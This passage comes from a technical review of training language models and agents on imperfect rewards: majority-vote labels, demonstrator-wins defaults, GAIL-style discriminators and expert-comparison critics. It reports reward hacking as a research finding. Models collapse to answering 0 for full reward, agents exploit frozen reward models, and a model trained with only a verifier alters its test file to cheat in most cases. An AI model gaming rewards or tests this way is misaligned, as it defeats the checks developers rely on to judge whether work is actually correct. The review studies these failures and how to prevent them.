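The AIME gain is surprising because the majority answer was right on only 37 percent of problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that individual rewards can still be right when the label is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 7 and eight solutions give 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The majority label, 3, is wrong, but the other five solutions are also wrong and correctly earn 0. Because the model's wrong answers on AIME were scattered, 92 percent of its rewards were correct.

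Despite that figure, training in the example still pushes the model towards a wrong answer, because only the three solutions that answer 3 earn a reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, training on this reward drives the model towards always giving its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular false answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round.

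If learning on one question didn't affect the others, voting could make the model more consistent but couldn't correct a wrong majority. But Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 percent, so something learned on one question must have helped on others.

### Collapse

Longer training on more questions can undo these gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on majority-vote rewards and compared it with a model trained on true answers. The results were about equal on two of three training sets. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions, the majority-vote model's accuracy on separate tests rose for the first 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained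 on true answers kept improving. Just as accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

A model that always answers 0 earns full reward without solving anything, because the reward depends only on whether its answers agree with each other. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions was asked how to prepare a sugar solution. It correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines in three other Qwen models.

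Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They kept true answers for 1 percent of the problems and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing the problems on which the votes agreed most worked for this, so it needed no true answers.
- They collected all the votes from the original model and never updated them. The model being trained could then no longer raise its reward by changing the majority.

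They also saw no collapse when they trained on AIME 2024 alone. With only 30 problems, the model soon settled on an answer to each, and the reward then gave it nothing more to learn. This may be why the gains lasted for Zuo and colleagues, who also trained on small test sets.

### Scattered and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues explain why wrong majority answers often do so little damage. Reinforcement learning adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies them to the model as one update. At typical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still increased the expected true reward on 82 percent of them. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it changes the model in the same direction as the other wrong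 labels.

An update changes all the model's parameters at once, so it has a size and a direction. Write G for the update that true labels would give and G′ for the update from majority votes. Wilson and colleagues split G′ into two parts:

G′ = (1 − β)G + E

The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true update that is missing when we train on the votes. It acts like a smaller step in the right direction. E is the misdirection, a change at right angles to the true update, which moves the model away from the right direction.

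**Random errors.** If each reward has a chance e of being flipped between 0 and 1, a true reward r has an expected value of (1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = (1 − 2e)r + e. The training method subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the constant e, so the expected update equals (1 − 2e)G.

For example, if one of four solutions is correct, the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The correct solution gets a push of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If 20 percent of rewards flip at random, the expected rewards are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average is 0.35. The pushes become 0.45 and −0.15, exactly 60 percent of the true ones. The flips also add noise, which varies between questions and averages out in a large batch.

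**Shared errors.** Misdirection shrinks as the batch grows if the errors point in unrelated directions. The errors then add up like a random walk, growing with the square root of the number of questions, while the true update grows roughly in proportion to that number once the batch is large. Errors with a common direction also grow in proportion, so they never become small by comparison. Wilson and colleagues prove that, for a large batch, the size of the misdirection relative to the true update approaches

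ε × (size of a typical error / size of a typical true contribution) × √(ρₑ / ρ)

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, ρₑ measures how closely the errors align with one another, and ρ measures the same for the true contributions. If ρₑ is zero, the expression is zero. Otherwise, it is a lower limit that remains at any batch size.

The table shows the results of their full formula for a made-up case in which a fifth of the labels are wrong, errors and true contributions are equally large, and ρ is 0.02, close to the value they measured for one model.

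| Questions in the batch | Relative misdirection, scattered errors (ρₑ = 0) | Relative misdirection, shared errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 |

The two kinds of error look almost the same in a small batch. More data reveals the difference because only the scattered errors average out.

### Same error rate, different direction

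To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues took one set of solutions from a small Qwen model and corrupted the true rewards, either at random or by length. The random method flipped rewards, and the length method marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They then estimated the cosine between the update from the corrupted rewards and the update from the true rewards, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the corrupted update points partly backwards. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

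| Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 20 percent of the labels are wrong, random flips leave the direction intact, while the length rule destroys most of it. At 31 percent, training on the length rule's labels would start to make the model worse. An audit that reported only the error rate would not show this difference between the two datasets.

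Errors in majority-vote labels behaved like random flips. On five models from two families, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true update was within sampling error of 1, and the voting errors were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards would be. This fits how errors arise in mathematics, where the wrong majority answer might be 12 on one problem and 5/3 on the next. It also explains how training on majority votes can correct a wrong majority. One model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems it had not trained on. After training, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples alone.

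The collapse looks like the opposite case. When a model answers 0 to every question, its errors all follow one rule and don't cancel out within a batch. Wilson and colleagues did not follow their runs to the point of collapse, so this remains a plausible reading of Shafayat and colleagues' results.

### Limits of the result

Training on majority votes pushed the model in the right direction at each step, but it improved the majority answer much less than training on true labels did. Wilson and colleagues trained one Qwen model with true labels and another with votes, on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with true labels. Voting achieved about 90 percent of the gain that true labels produced in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy.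 It mostly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would otherwise have reached by a vote over many tries.

Doubling the batch didn't close the gap in an earlier comparison at step 10, so the misdirection within each step can't explain it. Errors that build up over time may partly explain it. Across nine steps, the errors from different steps shared a small component and accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would.

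The runs also lasted only 26 steps and used a single Qwen model. Qwen models sometimes improve even on rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes them an awkward choice for this question. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many questions, but they did not test this.

Their results also complicate Shafayat and colleagues' advice to fix the labels in advance, because fixed labels seem to protect against collapse but slow learning. At step 20, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, with a correct majority on 33 percent of questions compared with 35 percent. But they produced only 63 percent of the true update, while fresh votes produced 98 percent.

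A developer also can't tell from a result about whole batches which votes to trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies votes as labels for DPO, notes that a vote over a limited number of samples is more reliable on some prompts than on others.

### When a student corrects its teacher

Even when errors follow a rule, a model trained on them won't necessarily learn the rule. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study when a student model ends up more accurate than the weak teacher that labelled its data. In their main example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it does the opposite.

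A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, including its mistakes, but one that works from a summary of each review's meaning may not be able to. To copy the teacher's mistake on a glowing review of a film about a horrible crime, it would also have to mislabel similar reviews that the teacher labelled correctly, which would raise its training loss more than ignoring the mistake would.

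Lang and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The student must be robust, meaning that it usually gives the same verdict on a case and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. The mislabelled cases must also have many correctly labelled neighbours. They measure this with a number c: any sizeable share x of the correctly labelled cases must have neighbours among more than c times x of the mislabelled ones. Their theorem then limits the student's true error within each class:

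true error ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c) + u × 2a / (1 − 2a)

Here a is the teacher's error rate in that class, d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and u is the share of cases on which the student isn't robust. A large c can bring the limit below a, which guarantees that the student beats its teacher.

In a test on real film reviews, this happened for negative reviews but not for positive ones. On negative reviews, where the measured c was 0.85, the teacher was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student at most 4 percent across five training runs. On positive reviews, where c was only 0.50, the teacher was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent in its worst run.

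### Why "the incumbent wins" should produce shared errors

None of these experiments trained a judge on the rule "the incumbent wins". What follows is an inference from them.

Suppose a judge starts with equal scores for all answers and can detect two features in each pair: which answer is better and which has the incumbent's style. It is trained on 100 pairs, and the incumbent's answer is better in 80 of them. Each label first pushes the judge towards the winning answer's features with a strength of 0.5. The first round of pushes adds up to the following totals.

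| Labels | Push towards the better answer | Push towards the incumbent's style |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50 | 30 |
| 20% wrong at random | 30 | 18 |
| Incumbent always wins, so 20% wrong | 30 | 50 |

Random errors multiply the training signals for both quality and style by 0.6 (1 − 2e, where e is the error rate), so their ratio doesn't change. Default labels contain the same number of errors but make style the stronger signal. Further training widens the difference because style, unlike quality, can fit every default label on its own.

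The default is therefore more like the length rule than a majority vote. Wrong majority answers differ from problem to problem, but a demonstrator or a large model writes with much the same habits on every prompt. The default's errors all reward those habits, so collecting more pairs won't cancel the errors out. Style is also likely to be easier to learn than quality, since recognising a typical length or layout doesn't require checking facts.

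Lang and colleagues' theorem offers little protection here. It assumes that the teacher mislabels fewer than half the cases in each class. If the classes are "incumbent better" and "challenger better", the default mislabels every case in the second. Shuffling the answers and using the classes "A is better" and "B is better" lowers the error rate to 20 percent in each, which meets the assumption. For the theorem to help, though, the judge would also have to treat a pair and a restyled copy of it as neighbours and give both the same verdict. Training doesn't push the judge to do this if it can identify the source from the style, because it can then fit the labels perfectly without giving both the same verdict, just as the word-counting student can.

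The effect may not be large. Wilson and colleagues measured updates to an answering model, and a judge trained on pairs has a different loss. When they used an ordinary reward model as a source of rewards, its errors were strongly aligned across questions, but its update still had a cosine of 0.98 with the true one, so shared errors do little damage when they are small. The argument also applies only if the answers give some clue to who wrote them. If they give none, the default changes no verdicts under the formula v q + (1 − v)s.

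## Assuming the demonstrator is right in games and robotics

Researchers who train game-playing programs and robots have trained judges on the rule "the incumbent wins", with a demonstrator as the incumbent. Their experiments also have a true score, such as the points in a game or a simulator's record of whether the robot lifted the block. The researchers can hide this score during training and use it afterwards to check what the judge rewarded.

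### Automatic labels in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents (programs that choose actions) to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The agents' reward came from a model trained on comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. An annotator first compared 500 pairs of clips from an early agent that had only learned to imitate an expert game tester. In some runs, the researchers also paired each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip of the tester's play and automatically labeled the tester's clip as better, which added 1,000 labels without more work from the annotator.

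The default applied only to the early agent. As the agent improved, the annotator compared another 6,300 pairs of clips from its newer games, so the share of automatic labels fell from two thirds of the data at the start to 13 percent by the end. The annotator in these runs was a program that read the hidden game score, so its labels were accurate.

| Game | Tester's average score | Agent's score, with automatic labels | Effect of the automatic labels |
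|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Helped |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | No significant difference |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | No significant difference |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | No significant difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | No significant difference |
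| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Hurt |

Exploration is difficult in the three games where the labels helped. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, most short clips contain no points at all, so an annotator who goes by the score must call many pairs ties. A clip of the tester walking towards a key ties with a clip of the agent walking into a wall. The default label favours the tester, which is usually right over a whole game. This probably explains the gain, and it means a default can carry information that comparing the two clips would miss.

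In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A strong player opens a tunnel through the wall so that the ball destroys bricks from behind. The tester never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the poor demonstrations for the harm. An agent that learned from comparisons without demonstrations scored about 100. The evidence is weak, because the researchers ran each setup three times and Breakout scores vary widely depending on whether the agent happens to find the tunnel.

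Pong is the clearest case of an agent outplaying its demonstrator. The tester lost by 8 points on average and never won, while the agent won by 19. Agents without demonstrations also reached 19, so the default neither raised nor lowered the agent's score. The default labels applied only to comparisons between the tester and the agent as a beginner, and thousands of accurate comparisons covered the agent's better play later. Ibarz and colleagues credit this direct feedback for letting the agent surpass the demonstrator.

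Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit errors in the frozen model, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell. When comparisons continue during training, the annotator can mark down such behaviour as soon as it appears. However, the experiment didn't isolate errors that came from the default.

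Ibarz and colleagues also limited the damage from any single wrong label by calculating the loss as if the annotator answered at random 10 percent of the time. Suppose the reward model gives the tester's clip a 1 percent chance of being better, but the default label marks it as better. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two clips' scores would have a magnitude of 0.99 with the ordinary loss and 0.15 with the adjusted one.

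### The same default throughout training

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applies the default throughout training. Its method, GAIL, trains a discriminator to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The agent then learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. After each update, the agent's new behaviour becomes the next set of negative examples, however good it is.

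Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks, the agent almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid task it matched the demonstrator, while an agent trained only to predict the demonstrator's actions never got above 60 percent.

We can work out what the discriminator learns by looking at a single behaviour x. Write p_demo for how often the demonstrator does x and p_agent for how often the agent does it. Let D be the chance the discriminator gives that an example of x came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the chance that it came from the agent.) With equal amounts of data from both, x contributes this much to the cross-entropy loss:

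−[p_demo × log D + p_agent × log(1 − D)]

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when p_demo / D = p_agent / (1 − D). Solving for D gives

D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_agent)

A reward model trained on pairs learns the same thing in another form. Suppose each pair contains one behaviour from the demonstrator and one from the agent, in random order, and the label always favours the demonstrator's. When the pair consists of x and y, the label favours x if the demonstrator did x and the agent did y. The odds of this, compared with the reverse, are

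[p_demo(x) × p_agent(y)] / [p_demo(y) × p_agent(x)]

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log of these odds equals the gap r(x) − r(y). The scores that fit are therefore

r(x) = log(p_demo(x) / p_agent(x))

plus any constant. This is also log(D / (1 − D)), so the discriminator and the reward model contain the same information. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, use this quantity directly as a measure of how desirable a state is.

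The formula has no term for quality, so quality affects the score only if the demonstrator does good things more often than the agent does. Suppose a robot can pass a table on the left or the right, the two routes are equally good, and the demonstrators go left three times out of four.

| Agent's choices | D for left | D for right | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% left, 50% right | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
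| 75% left, 25% right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% left, 10% right | 0.45 | 0.71 | −0.18 | 0.92 |

In the first row, left leads by 1.10 points, or log 3. A judge would learn the same gap from accurate labels if left were the better route in three quarters of comparisons. The agent goes left more often until it matches the demonstrators, and if it passes them, right scores higher, although the routes haven't changed. A developer who trains the reward model only once, on the early agent, loses this correction. The gap then stays at 1.10, and an agent that maximises the score will always go left.

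Suppose the agent discovers a third route better than both. If the demonstrators take it once in 1,000 trips and the agent takes it once in five, the route's score is log(0.001 / 0.2), or −5.3, and the score falls further the more the agent uses the route. Ho and Ermon prove that their method minimises a measure of the difference between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's, which reaches zero only when the two match exactly, including the demonstrator's mistakes. If Ibarz and colleagues had kept adding automatic labels in Pong, the labels would have marked the agent's winning play as worse than the tester's losing play.

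### When the agent catches up

The default causes trouble even when the agent never surpasses the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator always succeeds and the agent succeeds in a fraction *a* of its attempts. A discriminator that looks only at success gives a successful attempt a 1 / (1 + *a*) probability of being the demonstrator's. This probability is 91 percent when the agent succeeds one time in ten, and 53 percent when it succeeds nine times in ten. When the agent always succeeds, the discriminator can no longer use success to tell the two apart, and it can lower its loss only by using something else that differs between the recordings, such as the lighting. With unlimited demonstrations from the same conditions, no other difference would exist, but a network can memorise accidental details of a hundred recordings.

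*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the wrong labels cause the harm. Its agents followed written instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in BabyAI, a simple grid world. Ordinary GAIL failed on all four levels tested. The researchers then used the true reward, which they didn't show to the agent, to find its successful attempts and remove them from the discriminator's negative examples. With this change, the agent needed at most a tenth as much experience. Since they changed only which examples the discriminator trained on, this is good evidence that the false labels were responsible.

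Developers can't normally filter this way, because it requires the true reward. The researchers instead created negative examples by pairing demonstrations with the wrong instructions. For example, a recording of someone walking to the yellow key becomes a negative example for "pick up a box". Positive and negative examples then both come from the demonstrator, so the discriminator can't tell them apart by source and has to compare the behaviour with the instruction. With additional discriminators that stop the agent from exploiting errors in the main one, this approach brought the agent close to a 100 percent success rate.

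Experiments with simulated robot arms show which features a discriminator uses instead of success. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained discriminators on camera images and 100 demonstrations by human operators. The task was to lift a red block, and the agent could earn up to 200 points per attempt. GAIL scored about 165 points with a rule that ended attempts once they started to look successful, which kept most successes out of the negative examples. When the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks, one of each, the score dropped to about 30.

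The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 demonstrations. Two further tests support this explanation:

- The researchers started the agent's training attempts from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer revealed the source. GAIL then did much better.
- They showed the discriminator 25 new demonstrations by human operators. It gave the demonstrations it had trained on scores close to 1, but it scored the new ones below 0.5 and so classified them as the agent's work.

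The second result is worse than deference to the demonstrator, because the discriminator favoured particular recordings and rejected equally good work from the same kind of source.

The researchers' remedy, called TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each recording. The arm has done nothing useful by then, so any difference between the demonstrator's frames and the agent's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator can tell these frames apart at least half the time, training reverses the loss on them, which makes the discriminator unlearn the cues it was using. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180, but only about 10 without random changes to the images, such as cropping and shifts in brightness.

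They also tried a reward that depended only on the source, with 1 for every frame from a demonstration and 0 for every frame from the agent. On the plain lifting task, agents trained on it still earned about half as much as TRAIL's agents. They could learn from this reward because their training also included the stored demonstrations, where the reward was 1. With the extra blocks, the agents learned almost nothing.

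### Treating the agent's behaviour as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the mistake is labelling the agent's behaviour as bad when nobody has checked it. They treat that behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and the demonstrations as known successes. The discriminator then learns to distinguish success from failure rather than the demonstrator from the agent.

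This requires a loss that works without any known failures. Write η for the share of the agent's attempts that succeed. If someone had checked every attempt, the average loss, which statisticians call the risk, would be

risk = η × S + (1 − η) × F

Here S is the average loss from labelling successes as successes, and F is the average loss from labelling failures as failures. We can measure S on the demonstrations, but F is unknown. Now label all of the agent's attempts as failures and call the average loss U. This mixes the loss on the real failures with the loss on the mislabelled successes:

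U = (1 − η) × F + η × S₀

S₀ is the average loss from labelling a success as a failure, which we can also measure on the demonstrations. Subtracting η × S₀ from U leaves the missing term, so

risk = η × S + U − η × S₀

Suppose half of the agent's attempts succeed, and the discriminator assigns an 80 percent probability of success to every success and 20 percent to every failure. The loss is 1.61 for labelling a success as a failure and 0.22 for labelling a failure correctly, so U, the average of the two, is 0.92. Subtracting half of 1.61 leaves 0.11, which is the failures' share of the risk, half of 0.22.

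The subtraction goes wrong when the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. If it gives them a 99 percent chance of success and gives all of the agent's attempts 10 percent, then S₀ is 4.61 and U is 0.11. The estimate for the failures becomes 0.11 − 2.30, or about −2.2. A real cross-entropy loss can't be negative, but training would keep pushing the estimate down, because more confidence about the demonstrations always lowers it. Xu and Denil therefore adopt a non-negative version from earlier work on positive-unlabelled learning:

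risk = η × S + max(−β, U − η × S₀)

The number β is a small allowance for sampling noise, and they set it to zero in all their imitation experiments. When the estimate falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction. This lowers the demonstrations' scores and raises the agent's, which undoes some of the memorising.

They compared the method with GAIL on three simulated tasks. They gave the discriminator camera images and measured reward per attempt instead of success rates.

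| Task | Demonstrations | Assumed share of successes (η) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.25 | Both methods came close to the demonstrator |
| Lifting a toy banana | 50 | 0.5 | The new method came close to the demonstrator and learned much faster than GAIL |
| Stacking two blocks | 200 | 0.7 | The new method clearly beat GAIL but fell short of the best possible performance |

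On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator became less and less likely to recognise new demonstrations as successes, while the positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted all of them and still rejected nearly all known failures. Positive-unlabelled learning also beat GAIL when the irrelevant blocks had one shape in the demonstrations and another in the agent's attempts, so that the shape always showed which source an example came from. But in the 2020 conference version of *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil acknowledge that performance on the two robot-arm tasks eventually levels off and declines.

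The assumed share of successes, η, may be part of the reason. On the lifting task, the discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure when η was too low, and classified everything as a success when it was too high. The best value differed between tasks and was found by trial, which is hard without a way to measure true performance. η also stayed fixed throughout training, although the real share of successes rises as the agent improves.

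Yan and colleagues set the value to 0.2 and found that it mattered little in their experiments. Their situation was easier because the true share couldn't drift in fixed recordings. In one setup, 200,000 of the 1.2 million unlabelled steps came from an expert, a share of 0.17. They used the first discriminator only to pick out likely failures, then trained a second one on those.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these approaches on fixed recordings of a robot arm. About a quarter of the 8,000 attempts at each task succeeded. The researchers used a small random sample of the successes as demonstrations and treated everything else as unlabelled. The table gives the average reward the resulting agents earned on two of the four tasks.

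| Source of the reward | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| A model trained on those same labels | 173 | 232 |
| The same model with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| The same model with positive-unlabelled learning | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The model in the second row learned from the same labels as in the first row, yet it was a better guide than those labels. The researchers had altered its training images at random and kept half of the unlabelled recordings out of its training, so it couldn't memorise which recordings were demonstrations. Positive-unlabelled learning improved on it in both tasks. The test suited that method, though, because the demonstrations were drawn at random from all the successes and so didn't reflect one person's habits, as a human demonstrator's would.

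Positive-unlabelled learning still defines success by the demonstrations. A technique the demonstrator never used appears only in the agent's data, just as failures do, and the formula has no term that separates the two. Xu and Denil note that their loss encourages the discriminator to accept a certain proportion of the agent's behaviour, but that the network's own tendencies determine which behaviour it accepts. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, which left little room to improve on them.

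An agent can still surpass its demonstrator by doing the same things more efficiently. In the block-lifting tests by Żołna and colleagues, the TRAIL agents scored higher than the human operators they had learned from. The TRAIL discriminator classified single frames, and a frame with the block in the air looks like a demonstration no matter how quickly the arm lifted it. The agents probably scored higher because they lifted the block sooner and held it longer. The tunnel in Breakout is a different kind of improvement, because it leads to screens that don't appear in any demonstration.

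## Training language-model critics to prefer the expert

Developers of language models often lack the true score that researchers in games and robotics usually had and chose to hide. No program can mark an essay or a financial analysis, but expert examples are plentiful, such as highly voted answers on question-and-answer sites. The obvious way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the examples word by word. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) argues that this doesn't teach a model to reason the way reinforcement learning does on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the rule "the expert's answer is better" can supply one.

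Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) was an early version of this idea. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) started with a model already trained to imitate a set of chat answers. Chen and colleagues had the model answer 50,000 of the same prompts, then trained it, with a loss like DPO's, on pairs in which the dataset's answer always won. The improved model wrote the losing answers for the next round. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the examples limit how much the model can improve, because training stops once its answers match them. They call the examples human, although OpenAI's models produced the dialogues in their dataset.

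In one of their examples, a user asks how commuters in Southampton travel. The original model answered that 55 percent go by car. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and suggested buses. After one round of training, the model stopped giving percentages too. This was probably an improvement, since the model may have invented its figures, but the label would have favoured the same answer even if 55 percent had been correct.

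### How RARO works

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it answers questions. As the critic, it compares the policy's answers with the expert's. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. It does this 16 times.
2. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, but not the policy's reasoning.
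3. The critic reasons in writing, then picks one of the two answers or calls a tie.
4. The verdict sets a reward for each role, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

In mathematics, the critic's prompt asks which answer is correct, but the reward depends only on who wrote it.

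The critic receives a reward of 0.55 for calling a tie, so it should call one only when its confidence in the likelier answer is below 55 percent. If it is 70 percent sure which answer is the expert's, picking that answer has an expected reward of 0.7. For poetry, Cai and colleagues lowered the reward for a tie to 0.5, so calling a tie never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

Ties also make the policy's reward steadier. Suppose the policy and the expert both answer π. Without ties, the critic has to guess, so the same correct answer sometimes earns the policy 1 and sometimes 0. A tie earns it 0.6 every time.

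### What the policy gained

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In the first, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, as in 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The second used DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third was writing poetry. The expert answers were published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. GPT-5 also judged whether the policy's poem or the published one was better.

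| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion (wins against the expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a true verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | none available |

RARO achieved 94 percent of the verifier's gain on Countdown and 60 percent on DeepMath. These are large gains for a method that never checks an answer, but the default label "expert wins" was unusually safe on both tasks because the expert was always right. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and the researchers discarded every puzzle it couldn't solve. On DeepMath, the expert answers were the dataset's reference answers. The label could therefore mislead only when the policy was also right. Neither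 task shows what the critic learns when the expert's answer is sometimes worse than the policy's.

Iterative DPO used the same default, with the expert's answer as the winner and the policy's as the loser, yet it left the 7B model less accurate on DeepMath than before any training. A likely cause is that the expert answers came without any reasoning. They were correct, so wrong labels can't explain the drop. The DPO runs started from the fine-tuned model, which seems to have learned to answer immediately. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at 40.7 percent however many tokens (short pieces of text) it could use for reasoning, while RARO's rose from 33.1 percent with 256 tokens to 61.3 percent with 4,096.

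Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the policy and the critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| Critic trains only on the policy's latest answers | 35.4% |
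| Untrained model | 29.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point drop without ties could be chance. The larger drops are better evidence, and Cai and colleagues traced them to specific failures. A critic that couldn't reason called every pair a tie, which maximizes its expected reward when its confidence never reaches 55 percent. The policy then earned a reward of 0.6 whatever it wrote, so it had nothing to learn from. A critic that saw only recent answers stopped catching the policy's earlier tricks, and the policy cycled through them.

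### Small edits without better fixes

The same default failed to teach correctness in a study of bug fixing. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model on 22,000 faulty Python programs from coding competitions, each with a human-written fix. The discriminator is a classifier that reads the problem, the faulty program and one fixed version, and estimates the probability that a human wrote the fix. Like RARO's critic, it doesn't see the policy's reasoning, but unlike that critic, it doesn't do any reasoning itself.

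When this probability was the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits, as humans do, but its accuracy did not improve. Damani and colleagues conclude that style is easier to imitate than correctness, because the size of an edit is visible in the examples while correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct fixes, its reward would have worked as a verifier.

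Once the policy's edits were as small as the human ones, the discriminator could no longer tell them apart by size. It could still have used the policy's failed fixes to do so, but it apparently didn't learn to, which makes the result stronger than it may seem.

Damani and colleagues' main method, VARL, adds a verifier. Its reward is

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the demonstrations. A failed fix earns nothing, however human it looks.

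| Task | Starting point | Verifier and discriminator | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 50% correct | 65% correct, with small edits | Similar accuracy, but often rewrites the whole program |
| Stories | 2% wins against human stories | 22% wins | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories have an ominous tone |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a test file the model can alter | 20% solved | 60% solved, about 1% cheating | Over 96% cheating |

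In one faulty program, a line sorts a list but stores nothing, because Python's sort method returns no value. The model trained only to imitate human fixes corrected a different error and left that line unchanged. VARL's model corrected both errors and kept the rest of the program. The model trained with the verifier alone rewrote the whole program, and its version was still wrong.

For stories, the "verifier" was an AI judge that compared each story with a human one, so this row doesn't show that the discriminator works alongside fact-checking. Only about 10 percent of the human stories had an ominous tone, so the discriminator could recognise the narrow formula the judge had rewarded as unusual.

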